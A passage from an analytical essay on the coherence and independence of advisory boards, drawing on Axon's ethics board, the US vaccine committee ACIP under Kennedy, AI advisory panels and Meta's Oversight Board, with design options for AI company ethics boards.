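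The council's membership is also unclear. Reports at its launch listed eight members, but by June 2026 OpenAI's page listed six. The page still had its original date, called the six "this initial group" and mentioned no departures. If two members did leave, the page gives no reason, so it would be wrong to assume they left over the erotic mode. Unannounced departures could still change the council's advice without readers knowing why.

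### Whether rejection softened the advice

The members of Axon's board didn't soften their advice after the company rejected some of it. In 2019 they had told Axon to wait for better technology, and in 2022 most of them opposed even a pilot with every safeguard they had asked for. They knew that Axon might run the pilot anyway, so they also specified the controls it would need. They made clear that they preferred no pilot, whereas a board that offered conditions in place of a refusal could lower its standards without admitting it.

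If the reports are accurate, OpenAI's council also opposed a plan that it knew the company favoured. That is evidence against the idea that advisers give in as soon as they learn what a company wants, but it can't show how they respond over time when their advice is refused. To learn that, outsiders would need to see the council's later advice on a similar product.

These cases support only limited conclusions, partly because outsiders are most likely to hear about a board when its members object publicly. A board that quietly learned to please the company would probably produce no dispute to report. Confidentiality also hides some of the evidence. Axon's board had to keep its discussions of a product private if the company never released it. The resignation statement doesn't say which earlier advice Axon had rejected, so nobody can check whether the board became more cautious after each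 rejection.

Having their advice accepted may put as much pressure on advisers as having it refused. In 2019 Axon's board praised the company as "fastidious" about keeping its promises, and by the end of 2020 the board had won several changes. Advisers with such a good relationship might hold back criticism to protect it. Axon's board members voted against a project that Friedman called one of Smith's dreams, so they don't seem to have held back in that case.

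The Axon case gives more support to the idea that a company can get milder advice by replacing its advisers. The members who resigned held to their view and published it after they left, while Axon appointed a new council with a narrower role and put one of its own executives in charge.

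## Who controls the members and remit of public advisory boards

Axon formed a new council only after most of its old board had resigned. Government officials often don't have to wait for resignations, because whoever appoints a public board's members can usually dismiss them too. The continuity of a board's advice may therefore depend less on the board's powers than on who can appoint its members, remove them or close the board. A board can also reverse its advice without mass dismissals, as the biosecurity board did over bird flu, but replacing all the members changes the advice faster and requires no new evidence.

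### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) governs most committees of outsiders that advise the federal government. Congress passed it amid worries that such committees were multiplying and that the public couldn't see how they worked. The Act leaves policy decisions to the president and federal officials.

An agency must file a charter describing each committee's purpose, and the committee normally ends after two years unless the agency renews the charter. *Secretary Kennedy Plays Long Game* (Mayer, 2026) describes this rule as an opportunity for an official who wants to change a committee. The membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and for the committee's work, and the agency must guard against improper influence from special interests or the appointing official. Meetings are normally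 open to the public.

That official still has most of the control. The Act doesn't fix how long members serve or require a reason for dismissing them. It also doesn't define a fair balance, and a federal appeals court has accepted that agencies can strike many different balances. Whoever renews the charter can also change the committee's remit. Open meetings let outsiders compare a committee's new advice with its old advice, but the Act doesn't require new members to mention or explain any difference.

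### A written method for recommending vaccines

Since 1964, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has recommended how Americans should use vaccines. It advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose director can adopt or reject its recommendations. Once the director adopts one, most private insurers must cover the vaccine at no cost to the patient. Public programmes for veterans and poorer families also rely on the committee's lists.

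ACIP's advice carries so much legal weight that the committee only just counts as advisory. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court said that a similar health task force had stopped being an advisory committee once Congress let it issue binding recommendations. In *Scheduling Order* (Murphy, 2026), a federal judge asked whether ACIP still came under FACA, and both sides agreed that it did.

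ACIP also has a more detailed method than most advisory boards. In 2010 it adopted GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence, and it later added a framework for turning that evidence into recommendations. CDC's *ACIP Evidence to Recommendation User's Guide* (2020) divides the framework into seven parts.

| Part | What the members have to judge |
|---|---|
| The problem | Whether the disease matters to public health |
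| Benefits and harms | How large each is, which is greater, and how certain the evidence is |
| Values | Whether the people who would get the vaccine think its benefits are worth the harms |
| Acceptability | Whether doctors and others affected would accept the recommendation |
| Resource use | Whether it would be a sensible use of money and staff |
| Equity | How it would affect differences in health between groups |
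| Feasibility | Whether it could work in practice |

A work group, a subcommittee that reviews the research and drafts options for the full committee, fills in a table with these headings. For each judgment it ticks one answer, such as "small" or "moderate", cites its evidence and records any dissent. The overall certainty is usually the lowest rating among the critical outcomes, so it is usually low when the evidence about a serious side effect is weak, even if there is strong evidence that the vaccine prevents disease.

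The framework leaves the final judgment to the members. For example, it sets no limit on how many people it is worth vaccinating to prevent one case. But a later reader can see which judgments led to a recommendation, and so which would have to change to justify a different one.

The committee used the framework to decide whether adults aged 27 to 45 should get the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which can cause cancer. The members found that the benefit varied from person to person and that a routine recommendation would cost a lot. They chose *shared clinical decision-making*, in which doctor and patient decide together, over a routine recommendation, which makes vaccination the default. Before 2025 the CDC had used this category for only four vaccines, each time for particular age groups and after the committee had applied the framework. A later committee could follow these precedents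 or argue that its own case differs.

### Seventeen dismissals

On 9 June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. He named the first of their replacements two days later. The committee's legal powers stayed the same, so this is an unusually clear test of how much depends on who the members are.

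Kennedy (2025), in *RFK Jr.: HHS Moves to Restore Public Trust in Vaccines*, said he was replacing ACIP's members to avoid conflicts of interest. The law firm Manatt disputes this in *Secretary Kennedy Fires, Quickly Renames CDC Vaccine Advisory Committee Members*, pointing out that the committee met in public, published the information it considered and vetted its members for conflicts. A conflict of interest would also normally be a reason to remove only the member who has it, so to justify removing all 17, Kennedy would need to show that the whole committee was compromised.

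His department also gave a more political reason. According to BioWorld's *US HHS guts vaccine advisory committee*, it complained that the Biden administration had appointed every member, 13 of them in the previous year, and that the new administration couldn't have chosen a majority until 2028. It accused the Biden administration of trying to "lock in public health ideology". Fixed terms are supposed to stop a new government from taking over a committee at once, so the department was objecting to their intended effect. But its complaint about the 13 appointments was reasonable, because when one administration fills three-quarters of the seats in a year, fixed terms protect that administration's choices more than a mixture of views.

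Kennedy's supporters also say the old members were one-sided. Siri, who was a lawyer for Kennedy's presidential campaign, argues in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the members cared about promoting vaccines and had little regard for safety. He does not identify which of the committee's recorded judgments about harm he thinks were wrong, which makes his claim harder to assess.

### What changed after the dismissals

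The government changed vaccine policy five times in eight months, and the committee voted on only three of the changes.

| Date | Change | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The CDC stopped recommending COVID vaccines in pregnancy and moved healthy children to shared decision-making | Kennedy, without asking the old committee |
| June 2025 | Flu vaccines should no longer contain thimerosal, a preservative | The new committee |
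| September 2025 | COVID vaccination became a shared decision for adults and children | The new committee |
| December 2025 | Parents should decide individually on hepatitis B vaccine for babies whose mothers test negative | The new committee, by eight votes to three |
| January 2026 | The number of routine childhood vaccinations fell from 17 to 11 | The CDC's director, without asking the new committee |

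The CDC put all three of the new committee's votes into effect, so its members had plenty of influence. Kennedy had chosen these members himself, yet in January the government bypassed them too, which shows that a host may bypass even sympathetic advisers.

A CDC web page still described GRADE and the framework in August 2026, but Kennedy's department had removed representatives of medical organisations from the work groups that prepare the tables, calling the organisations "special interest groups". The medical groups that later sued also alleged that members and invited speakers had made misleading claims before the votes. No court has decided whether the new members applied the framework properly.

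A reversal after a change of members can still be coherent. On hepatitis B, the new majority could have gone through the old table and marked each judgment it disputed. Readers would then know whether the members had new evidence about harm, or had the same evidence and gave more weight to parents' preferences. If the members skip this step, outsiders can learn from the vote only that the membership changed.

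### The lawsuit

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in July 2025, at first over the COVID changes and later over the new members and their votes. Judge Murphy ruled on 16 March 2026 that the groups were likely to win on the new members and the January schedule (Murphy, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). Pending a final decision, he suspended that schedule, 13 of Kennedy's appointments and every vote those members had taken.

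Murphy found that at most six of the committee's 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. Choosing members had historically taken about two years and included letters of recommendation and a detailed review, but Kennedy's choices had taken less than four months even on a generous estimate. Murphy accepted that some members might have relevant experience he hadn't seen, because the government had relied on short biographies from the committee's website. Siri, who thinks the ruling was wrong, also faults the government's lawyers for this.

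American agencies may change their policies, but courts expect them to acknowledge a change and give reasons. Murphy found that the government had not explained its new way of choosing members and had given no reason, other than a request from the president, for bypassing the committee in January. The court was applying something close to the third test of coherence, but to the host. A private AI company that replaces its advisers has no comparable duty to explain why.

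The order suspended the new members but didn't reinstate the 17 Kennedy had dismissed. The law restricted his power to appoint members much more than his power to dismiss them.

The ruling has serious critics. Murphy held that Congress had required the CDC to involve ACIP in changing the vaccine schedule, because several statutes refer to the committee's recommendations. But the Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* describes the schedule as a process that has no specific statutory provisions and that the committee gradually came to lead. Retsef Levi, one of the suspended members, questioned whether a judge was qualified to assess the members' expertise. He was speaking to The Defender, which opposes the ruling (*HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, tdefender 2026).

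In *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, Malone and Malone (2026), another suspended member and his wife, cite as precedent the Biden administration's replacement of the members of two scientific committees at the Environmental Protection Agency in 2021, which survived a court challenge. The Trump administration removed Biden-era members of the agency's committees in 2025. Wholesale replacement therefore isn't unique to Kennedy, though the comparison doesn't settle whether his replacements were qualified.

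The government appealed on 29 April (US District Court for the District of Massachusetts, *Defendants Notice of Appeal*, 2026). In June its lawyers complained that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system" (Woodward and Zorn, *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, 2026). They contested only the suspension of the members, so even if they win, the old schedule will stay in force and the new committee's votes will remain suspended for now.

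At the hearing on 6 October, the chief judge of the appeals court said Murphy hadn't explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The government argued that any new members would probably need a court's approval too. The CDC nevertheless asked for nominations at the end of October. By mid-November it had cancelled three meetings and scheduled the next for February 2027, Jaxen reported in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* (2026). Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* (2026) reported in early December that Kennedy still hadn't filled the seats.

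The old policy has therefore survived because nobody can change it. In August 2026 the FDA approved Moderna's new flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over, but private insurers don't have to cover it because there is no committee to recommend it. Patients can still rely on the committee's past recommendations but can't get new ones. AI boards would face new questions much more often.

### Rewriting the remit

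While the court was blocking Kennedy's appointees, his department changed the rules for choosing future appointees. The old charter, due for renewal in April 2026, required expertise in vaccines or related fields. The new one also allows for knowledge of "recovery from serious vaccine injuries", according to HealthDay's *New Rules May Allow Broader Picks for CDC Vaccine Panel* (2026). The new charter also no longer guarantees that the CDC will publish the committee's guidance in the weekly bulletin that doctors rely on.

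The remit changed as well. The Associated Press's *Updated rules for CDC vaccine advisory panel reflect Kennedy skepticism* (2026) reports that the committee's renewed charter directs it to look at gaps in safety research, the cumulative effects of vaccines and other countries' schedules. A lawyer for the paediatricians called this an attempt to undermine the committee. The department said the renewal was routine and did not signal a wider policy change.

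Studying harms is a reasonable job for a vaccine committee, and the old framework already required it. But Murphy judged the members partly against the charter's list of qualifications. If an official can rewrite that list after losing in court, the charter restrains him only until its next renewal.

An official can also add seats, and so could create a new majority without dismissing anyone. Malone (2026), in *Revised Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) Charter*, reports that an amendment in December 2025 raised the number of voting members from 15 to as many as 19. The figure of 15 is hard to reconcile with the 17 members Kennedy had dismissed.

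### How fixed terms can hide a change

Suppose the seven members of the invented board prefer waits of 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 days. The company can't dismiss them, but it can fill a seat whenever a term ends. One term ends before each review, starting with the most cautious member's, and every newcomer wants no wait at all. The median preference falls from 30 days to 20, then 10, then zero. If the company had replaced all seven members at once, the median would have dropped straight from 30 days to zero, and the change would have been obvious.

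With a review every six months, the fixed terms delay the change by about a year. They also make an obvious break look like drift, since each figure is fairly close to the one before. If the least cautious members' terms ended first, the board would keep asking for 30 days through three replacements and drop to zero at the fourth. Fixed terms give outsiders time to object, but only if someone tracks the appointments as well as the advice.

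### The Homeland Security AI board

The US Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board had little time to develop a policy. President Biden called for it in an October 2023 executive order, and in April 2024 the department named 22 members to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport. The members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with academics, civil rights advocates and elected officials.

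In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, that suggested voluntary responsibilities for each group involved. For example, cloud companies would control access to their systems, and AI developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities.

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the department's acting head ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the AI board and a panel investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies, and invited the former members to reapply. Trump revoked Biden's order the same day. The AI board ended after nine months without any dispute over its advice, unlike Google's 2019 council, which the company closed over a controversy.

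Companies can still use the framework, but it is a poor substitute for a record of decisions. A successor board could adopt the principle that developers should test for dangerous capabilities and still not know how bad a result the first board would have tolerated. If the first board's members had advised on even two or three particular systems, the next board would have had more to follow.

### Two panels with written terms

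The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is one of two newer AI bodies with stronger formal protection. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025, acting on a proposal from the Secretary-General's earlier advisory body. The Secretary-General proposed 40 experts after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years, over the objection of the United States. They serve as individuals and don't represent their governments.

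The panel's main task is to summarise the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects in yearly reports, the first for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026. The reports may inform policy but must not prescribe it, and the panel must not deal with military uses. Because the panel makes no recommendations, it can't be incoherent by contradicting them, but it can still weigh similar evidence differently from one year to the next.

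The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to support the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable models. The panel can send the office a *qualified alert* if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or is powerful enough to come under the Act's strictest rules. It must give its reasons. The Commission may then demand information from the company or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to. The panel can't open an investigation, fine a company or take a model off the market.

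The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models only since August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether the alert works. It could provide useful precedents. If the panel published its reasons for issuing each alert, and for not issuing one in a similar case, outsiders could compare them.

| Body | Who chooses the members | Term | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACIP | The US health secretary | Up to four years, though Kennedy ended 17 terms early | The department lets the charter lapse |
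| Homeland Security AI board | The homeland security secretary | Lasted nine months | The department ended every membership |
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Three years | The Assembly passes another resolution |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Two years, renewable | EU legislators amend the AI Act |

The UN panel is the hardest of the four for any one government to capture. The United States opposed it but couldn't prevent it, whereas a single American official could end the Homeland Security board in a day. But all 40 UN panel members began their terms together, so the General Assembly could replace the whole panel in 2029 without dismissing anyone. The European Commission can't abolish its panel alone, but it chooses the members, decides whether to renew them and receives their alerts. An expert who hopes for a second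 term may therefore hesitate to send an unwelcome alert.

### When replacement corrects a bad policy

On this evidence, fixed terms and written methods mostly slow the replacement of a policy. They protect it for longer only if someone other than the host can enforce them, as Murphy did for the vaccine committee ACIP and the General Assembly could for its panel. Kennedy kept ACIP's method but got different recommendations by changing the people who applied it.

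Slowing the replacement of members isn't always good, because a consistent policy can be a bad one. If the invented board's laboratory test turned out to be uninformative about real attacks, and its members kept defending it, the company would be right to look for new advisers. But outsiders can't simply trust a host to know when that has happened. At the Environmental Protection Agency, each administration could describe its own replacements of committee members as a repair.

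It would be easier to tell whether a host had replaced members to improve the board or to control it if new members first had to review a few of their predecessors' decisions using the old written method. They could reject the method, but they would have to say which step was wrong and what they would have advised instead. A host could still pick people who shared its views, but they would have to commit to a position publicly before they knew what the next case was.

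## Published decisions and a duty to reply at Meta's Oversight Board

Meta can't dismiss the members of its Oversight Board, whereas Kennedy could replace the members of the vaccine committee. The board decides whether particular posts may stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and Meta has to obey. It also recommends changes to Meta's rules, but Meta can refuse them. The same members do both jobs, so outsiders can compare binding decisions and advice from one group of people. The comparison is imperfect because a decision usually concerns one post, while a recommendation may affect everyone who uses Facebook.

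### From an appeal to Meta's reply

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic fake video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to say that refugees were welcome even if they raped women. The councillor and another person reported the video and appealed, but nobody at Meta reviewed it either time. The second person took the case to the board, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026).

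Users must exhaust Meta's own appeals before they can go to the board, but Meta can also refer cases. A committee of board members chooses which cases to hear. The board promises in its charter to look for those with the most potential to guide later decisions (Oversight Board, 2023). Its bylaws give the committee up to 90 days to choose a case, and the board aims to decide it within another 90 (Oversight Board, 2025).

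A panel of five members then studies the post, Meta's reasons and any outside advice it requested. The board's staff pick the panel at random where they can, but at least one member must come from the region the post most affects. Meta can refuse some requests for information, for example on privacy grounds. The panel votes, with no abstentions, and drafts a decision that includes its reasons and any dissent. The rest of the board can comment on the draft, and a majority of the whole board can send the case to a new panel.

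Without a vote of the full board, different panels might contradict one another, as the English ethics committees did when they reviewed the same proposal separately. Expedited and summary decisions don't go to that vote, so they have less protection against such contradictions.

| What the board issues | Does it bind Meta? | What Meta must do |
|---|---|---|
| Standard decision on a post | Yes, unless obeying would break the law | Carry it out within seven days |
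| Expedited decision, made within 30 days in urgent cases | Yes, with the same exception | Carry it out within seven days |
| Summary decision, after Meta has admitted a mistake | Yes, with the same exception | Usually nothing more, since Meta has already reversed itself |
| Recommendation attached to a decision | No | Reply in public within 60 days |
| Policy advisory opinion, which Meta requests | No | Reply in public within 60 days |

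On 17 September 2026, the board ordered Meta to remove the councillor video. It also made nine recommendations, according to PetaPixel's *Meta’s Oversight Board Orders the Company to Remove Deepfake Videos From Facebook* (2026). Meta therefore had a week to take down the video and until 16 November to answer the recommendations.

The company had 30 days to reply when the board issued its first decisions, according to Facebook's *Responding to the Oversight Board’s First Decisions* (2021). The bylaws now allow 60 days, although Meta still promises a reply in 30 in its *Further asked questions*. The US transportation secretary has 90 days to answer the National Transportation Safety Board, but the law expressly requires the secretary to give reasons for a refusal, while the bylaws don't expressly require this of Meta.

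### Meta's rules and human rights

The board asks whether Meta followed its own content policies and values, and pays particular attention to human rights norms that protect free expression. Under international human rights law, governments may restrict speech only through clear rules, for a legitimate purpose, and no more than necessary. The board applies similar reasoning to Meta, a private company. According to the case-law database CYRILLA, the board upheld Meta's removal of a post that compared ethnic Serbs to rats, finding that removal was necessary to deal with severe hate speech.

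Human rights norms are more stable than Meta's content policies because Meta can't rewrite them, but they are also more abstract. Two board members could agree that Meta should remove only what is necessary and still disagree about a particular joke. The content policies are more specific, so the two standards partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Some critics wanted human rights to play a larger part. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ranking Digital Rights finds Facebook Oversight Board bylaws reflect improved remedy* quotes the research group's view that the original bylaws were real progress but needed significant improvement.

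Under the charter, members should also treat an earlier decision as "highly persuasive" when the facts, policies or other factors are "substantially similar". Persuasive precedents are weaker than binding ones, and "other factors" gives members plenty of room to distinguish a case they dislike. But advisory boards rarely have any such rule, and this one gives critics a reason to ask why a panel departed from an earlier decision. Critics have to use the full text of decisions, because the Oversight Board notes on its case summaries that they have no value as precedents.

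### Four altered videos

Since 2024 the board has decided several cases about altered or AI-generated videos that could mislead voters or the public. Four of them show how its policy developed.

| Video | Decision on the post | Advice to Meta |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden appearing to touch his granddaughter inappropriately, 2024 | Upheld. Meta could leave it up | Label altered media instead of removing it, unless it breaks another rule |
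| Protest footage paired with chants supporting Rodrigo Duterte, 2025 | Upheld, but Meta should have labelled it high-risk | Explain publicly what the labels are and how Meta applies them |
| AI-generated video about the Israel–Iran war, 2026 | Overturned, because Meta left it up without a high-risk label | Write separate rules for AI-generated content |
| Scottish councillor, 2026 | Overturned. Meta had to remove it as hate speech | Use high-risk labels more widely, limit the spread of deceptive videos and punish repeat offenders |

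In the Biden case, Meta's policy on manipulated media covered only AI-generated videos of people saying things they hadn't said. This video had been edited without AI and showed Biden doing something he hadn't done. The Oversight Board therefore found that the video didn't break the rule, but recommended that Meta change the rule. A board that could only make binding decisions might have been tempted to stretch the policy to reach a sensible result. Because this board could also give advice, it could apply the rule as written and criticise it in the same document.

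Meta began labelling AI-generated and altered content in 2024. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts this among the board's recommendations that Meta adopted. In its next two decisions, the board left each video up but thought it needed a label, which fits the Biden principle.

The two verdicts are harder to reconcile. In the Duterte case, the board upheld Meta's decision even though the post lacked a high-risk label (*Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*). Four months later, it overturned Meta's decision on the Israel–Iran video because that label was missing (*Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*). The verdict matters because the bylaws commit Meta to carrying out the board's decisions, but Meta can ignore a remark that it should have used a label.

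The board could defend the difference by pointing out that deceptive AI videos are especially dangerous during a war. But the Duterte video also spread during a political crisis, and the board thought it had significant potential to deceive people. Unless the board counts war as a relevant difference, or has changed its view of what a missing label means, it treated similar cases differently. The board gave the same practical advice in both cases, so the inconsistency would be in how it used its binding power, not in its view of when a video needs a label.

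The board followed the Biden principle in the councillor case when it ordered Meta to remove the video. The principle always allowed removal when a video broke another rule, and a majority found that this one broke the rule against hateful conduct by accusing refugees as a group of sexual violence. The majority also concluded that, if the video had not broken that rule, misleading people would have been a reason for a high-risk label but not for removal.

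Some members disagreed. One minority thought the video attacked the councillor's supposed views, not refugees. Another would have removed it as misinformation because the harm was serious and Meta rarely applies labels. This is a good reason to reconsider the Biden principle, which assumed that Meta could label videos instead of removing them. If Meta doesn't label them, following the precedent could leave the public with no protection.

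A board with several grounds for removal can also face List and Pettit's discursive dilemma. Suppose two of five panel members would remove a video only as hate speech, one would remove it only as misinformation, and two would leave it up. The panel would vote to remove the video, even though most members reject each ground for doing so. The Oversight Board avoided this with the councillor video because a majority agreed that it was hate speech.

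The board's advice didn't soften as Meta resisted it. After the Duterte decision, the board wanted Meta to explain its labels publicly, according to the Oversight Board's *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label*. Meta replied that its existing rules already described the label fully. The board then asked for a separate set of rules, and six months later for nine further changes, including click-through warning screens. More convincing deepfakes may partly explain the new requests, but people who expect drift would have predicted the opposite. Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* reports that Meta has made few changes to its AI labels and hasn't agreed to many of the board's recent recommendations about them.

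### What "adopted in part" covers

The board looks more influential in its overall figures. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two board members, reports that the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations by July 2026. It also reports that, by the board's count, Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part.

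That count may be too high. The board's annual report for 2024 gave a similar figure of 74 per cent, but this covered "implementation or progress", so it included some recommendations that Meta hadn't finished carrying out. The board does require Meta to prove that it has carried out a recommendation, and it records different results separately. In one table, it lists one recommendation as declined after Meta studied its feasibility, and another as carried out, as proved by published information.

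Meta publishes its own figures, but they don't give a comparable percentage. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) counts 326 recommendations that the company had answered by the end of 2025, though an answer can be a refusal. An appendix on Meta's progress in the second half of that year lists 89 entries, some of which combine similar recommendations.

| Meta's status | Transparency | Policy | Enforcement | Total |
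|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8 | 6 | 7 | 21 |
| In progress | 2 | 34 | 13 | 49 |
| Long term | 5 | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| No further updates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Meta sometimes marks a recommendation "complete" without doing everything the board asked. At least six of the 21 complete entries are recommendations that Meta says it implemented only in part. For example, the board wanted Meta to give researchers who had used CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, quick access to its replacement. To satisfy the board, Meta had to supply a list of those researchers and show that it had admitted at least 75 per cent of them within three weeks. Meta improved the application process but refused to share the list, then marked the recommendation complete.

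In another case, the board asked for figures on restrictions of accounts and pages, broken down by region and country. Meta pointed to reports that cover countries in the European Union, and considered the matter closed. Those reports may be a useful improvement, but they don't include figures for countries such as Brazil. If "in part" includes cases like these, a recommendation can count towards the 75 per cent even though Meta refused the part that mattered most to the board.

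Neither count comes from an independent body. A fair outside count would separate full adoption, partial adoption and promises, using the condition the board had set for each recommendation. The board makes this easier because it often states exactly when it will consider a recommendation implemented. Outsiders can also use these conditions to assess the board's coherence, by checking whether it later accepts less without explaining why.

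### What the critics say

Critics such as the legal scholar Evelyn Douek have objected to the board's narrow jurisdiction. At first, users could appeal only when Meta had removed a post, not when it had left one up. The board still can't review content such as private messages, Marketplace listings or anything on WhatsApp. Meta can also keep a case from the board if it decides a ruling could expose the company to criminal liability or government action.

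But the board's remit has grown. It can now hear appeals about posts that Meta left up, as it did for the councillor. It also took its first case about how Meta disables accounts, and found that the ban raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). The board can also give advice on matters it can't decide. It can't control the algorithms that choose what users see, but in September 2026 it recommended that they show high-risk AI content less prominently.

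Another objection is that the board depends on Meta's money. Meta funds the trust that pays for the board, and it appoints the trustees. Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board* argued that the board's credibility therefore depends on whether the trust is independent of the company. Under the bylaws, Meta must fund the trust at least six years in advance and can't take the money back. The trustees can't remove members for their decisions about posts, and the board chooses candidates for its own vacancies.

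These protections are much stronger than those Axon's board had, but Meta still has some influence. It decides how much to give in the next grant, so the board has most reason to worry about displeasing Meta as the current money runs out. An irrevocable grant therefore protects the board best if Meta renews it well before it ends.

The most serious challenge to the board's coherence came in January 2025, when Meta changed the rules the board applies. Meta dropped restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and on calling women "household objects or property". It also stopped automatically scanning for less severe violations. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the old approach had caused too many mistakes and too much censorship, but the company gave no data on error rates, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

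Suppose that in 2024 the board had ordered Meta to remove a post calling gay people mentally ill, and in 2026 it allowed an identical post. The decisions could still be coherent, because the charter gives precedents less weight when Meta's policies have changed. But the human rights norms would be the same, so the board would have to explain why those norms now allowed the post, or advise Meta to restore the old rule. If it did neither, its policy would have changed only because Meta's had.

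In April 2025 the board replied with several decisions on individual posts and 17 recommendations related to the changes. For example, it asked Meta to improve how it enforces its rules on bullying and harassment, and to keep comparing Community Notes, which let users add context to misleading posts, with professional fact-checking. At the end of 2025, Meta was still assessing whether it could make this comparison. The board kept criticising Meta's rules while applying them, but it could not stop Meta from changing them.

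### Five choices for an AI company

An AI company that wants an ethics board has to make five main choices, and the Oversight Board is only one possible result.

The company first has to decide what the board will do. Members could advise the company's directors, review new models before release, interpret its ethical principles, watch for extreme risks, or even choose some of the directors. Reviewing each release would give the board a series of comparable cases, and so more precedents than general advice on strategy would.

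It then has to choose a legal structure. An outside board is more independent and can hold the company to a contract. An internal board learns more about how the company works, but managers can dismiss its members or shut it down. Decisions about membership include who appoints and removes people, what expertise they need, how many hours they work and whether they are paid.

The rules for *decision-making* set the majority needed, how many members must be present, and whether the company must follow the board's decisions. Requiring a large majority may leave the board unable to act. The board also needs *resources*, including money, outside experts and information from the company. A company that controls the information can mislead its board even while answering every question, for example by burying a bad test result in a long report.

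The argument for binding decisions is that a company can't simply ignore them when they become expensive. Agreeing to them also makes the company's promise to outsiders more credible. The main argument against them is that few companies will give up that much control, so people who insist on a binding board may end up with no board. A contract to follow the board's decisions may also be weaker than it looks, because a company that breaks it may only have to pay compensation. Rights attached to a special class of shares are usually easier to enforce.

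Boards without binding power can still pressure a company by publishing their advice or resigning, and employees and shareholders may take their side. Axon paused its Taser drones after most of its board resigned, but returned to the idea within months, so this pressure may not last.

These arguments are all about influence. Someone who mainly wants a coherent policy has less reason to insist on binding decisions and more reason to care who picks the cases, who replaces the members and whether the board publishes its reasons.

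### A proposal from two members

Yoshino and Lemos think AI companies should set up bodies much like Meta's Oversight Board, on which they both sit. These bodies would publish reasoned decisions on whether companies have followed their stated values. Some decisions would bind the company and others would only advise it, but the company would have to respond publicly to both. Members would come from around the world, serve fixed and staggered terms, and lose their seats only for misconduct or a similar cause. The company would provide money it couldn't take back. The body would also need a remit that could adapt to new problems, and a duty to act on them.

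They also want standards that a company can't change when they become inconvenient, and suggest human rights law or principles the company has committed to in advance. To illustrate what is missing, they discuss Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose appointees now hold a majority on the company's board of directors. They call the trust innovative, but object that its governing agreement isn't public, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders can override it through powers that are poorly understood.

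Yoshino and Lemos sit on the Oversight Board, so they have an interest in presenting it as a model. They admit that it is "far from perfect" and that content moderation differs from AI governance. The features they recommend also serve different purposes.

| Feature | Does it support coherence? | Does it support influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Yes. Outsiders can compare cases | Yes. They can put pressure on the company |
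| Outside standards | Yes, if they are specific enough to apply | A little. They make refusal harder to justify |
| Fixed terms and removal only for cause | Yes, but staggered terms can disguise a gradual change | Indirectly. Members can risk unwelcome advice |
| Irrevocable funding | Indirectly. It reduces the pressure to please the company | Indirectly, for the same reason |
| Global membership | Not by itself, and agreement may be harder | Perhaps, if more people accept the board as legitimate |
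| Binding decisions | Little direct support | Yes |
| Duty to respond | Yes, if the company gives reasons | Yes |

Yoshino and Lemos say that published decisions create precedents, but their minimum requirements don't include a rule on precedent. A company copying their design should add one, so that the board is responsible for explaining any contradiction other people notice in its published decisions.

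Speed would be a greater problem for an AI board. The councillor video had been online for about ten months when the Oversight Board ruled on it. Meta can still delete a post after ten months, but an AI company can't retrieve a model that people have already downloaded. Even the Oversight Board's expedited decisions can take 30 days, which is the invented board's whole waiting period. The AI board would also have far fewer precedents.

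### Making the company answer

A duty to respond can help a board stay consistent even when the company refuses its advice. Suppose the invented board asks for a thirty-day wait before a model is released, and the company releases it after ten. If the company says nothing, members have to guess why, and may ask for ten days next time in the hope that the company will agree. If the company must explain itself, it might say that testers found every serious weakness in the first week. If members check this and find it is true, they can shorten the wait for all similar models and publish the reason; otherwise, they can say it is false and ask for thirty days again.

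The duty could also encourage drift. Members learn more from each reply about what the company will accept, so a board that wants a high adoption rate could lower its demands to match. This would be harder to do unnoticed if the board, whenever it changed its advice, had to quote the company's reason for its last refusal and say whether it agreed with it.

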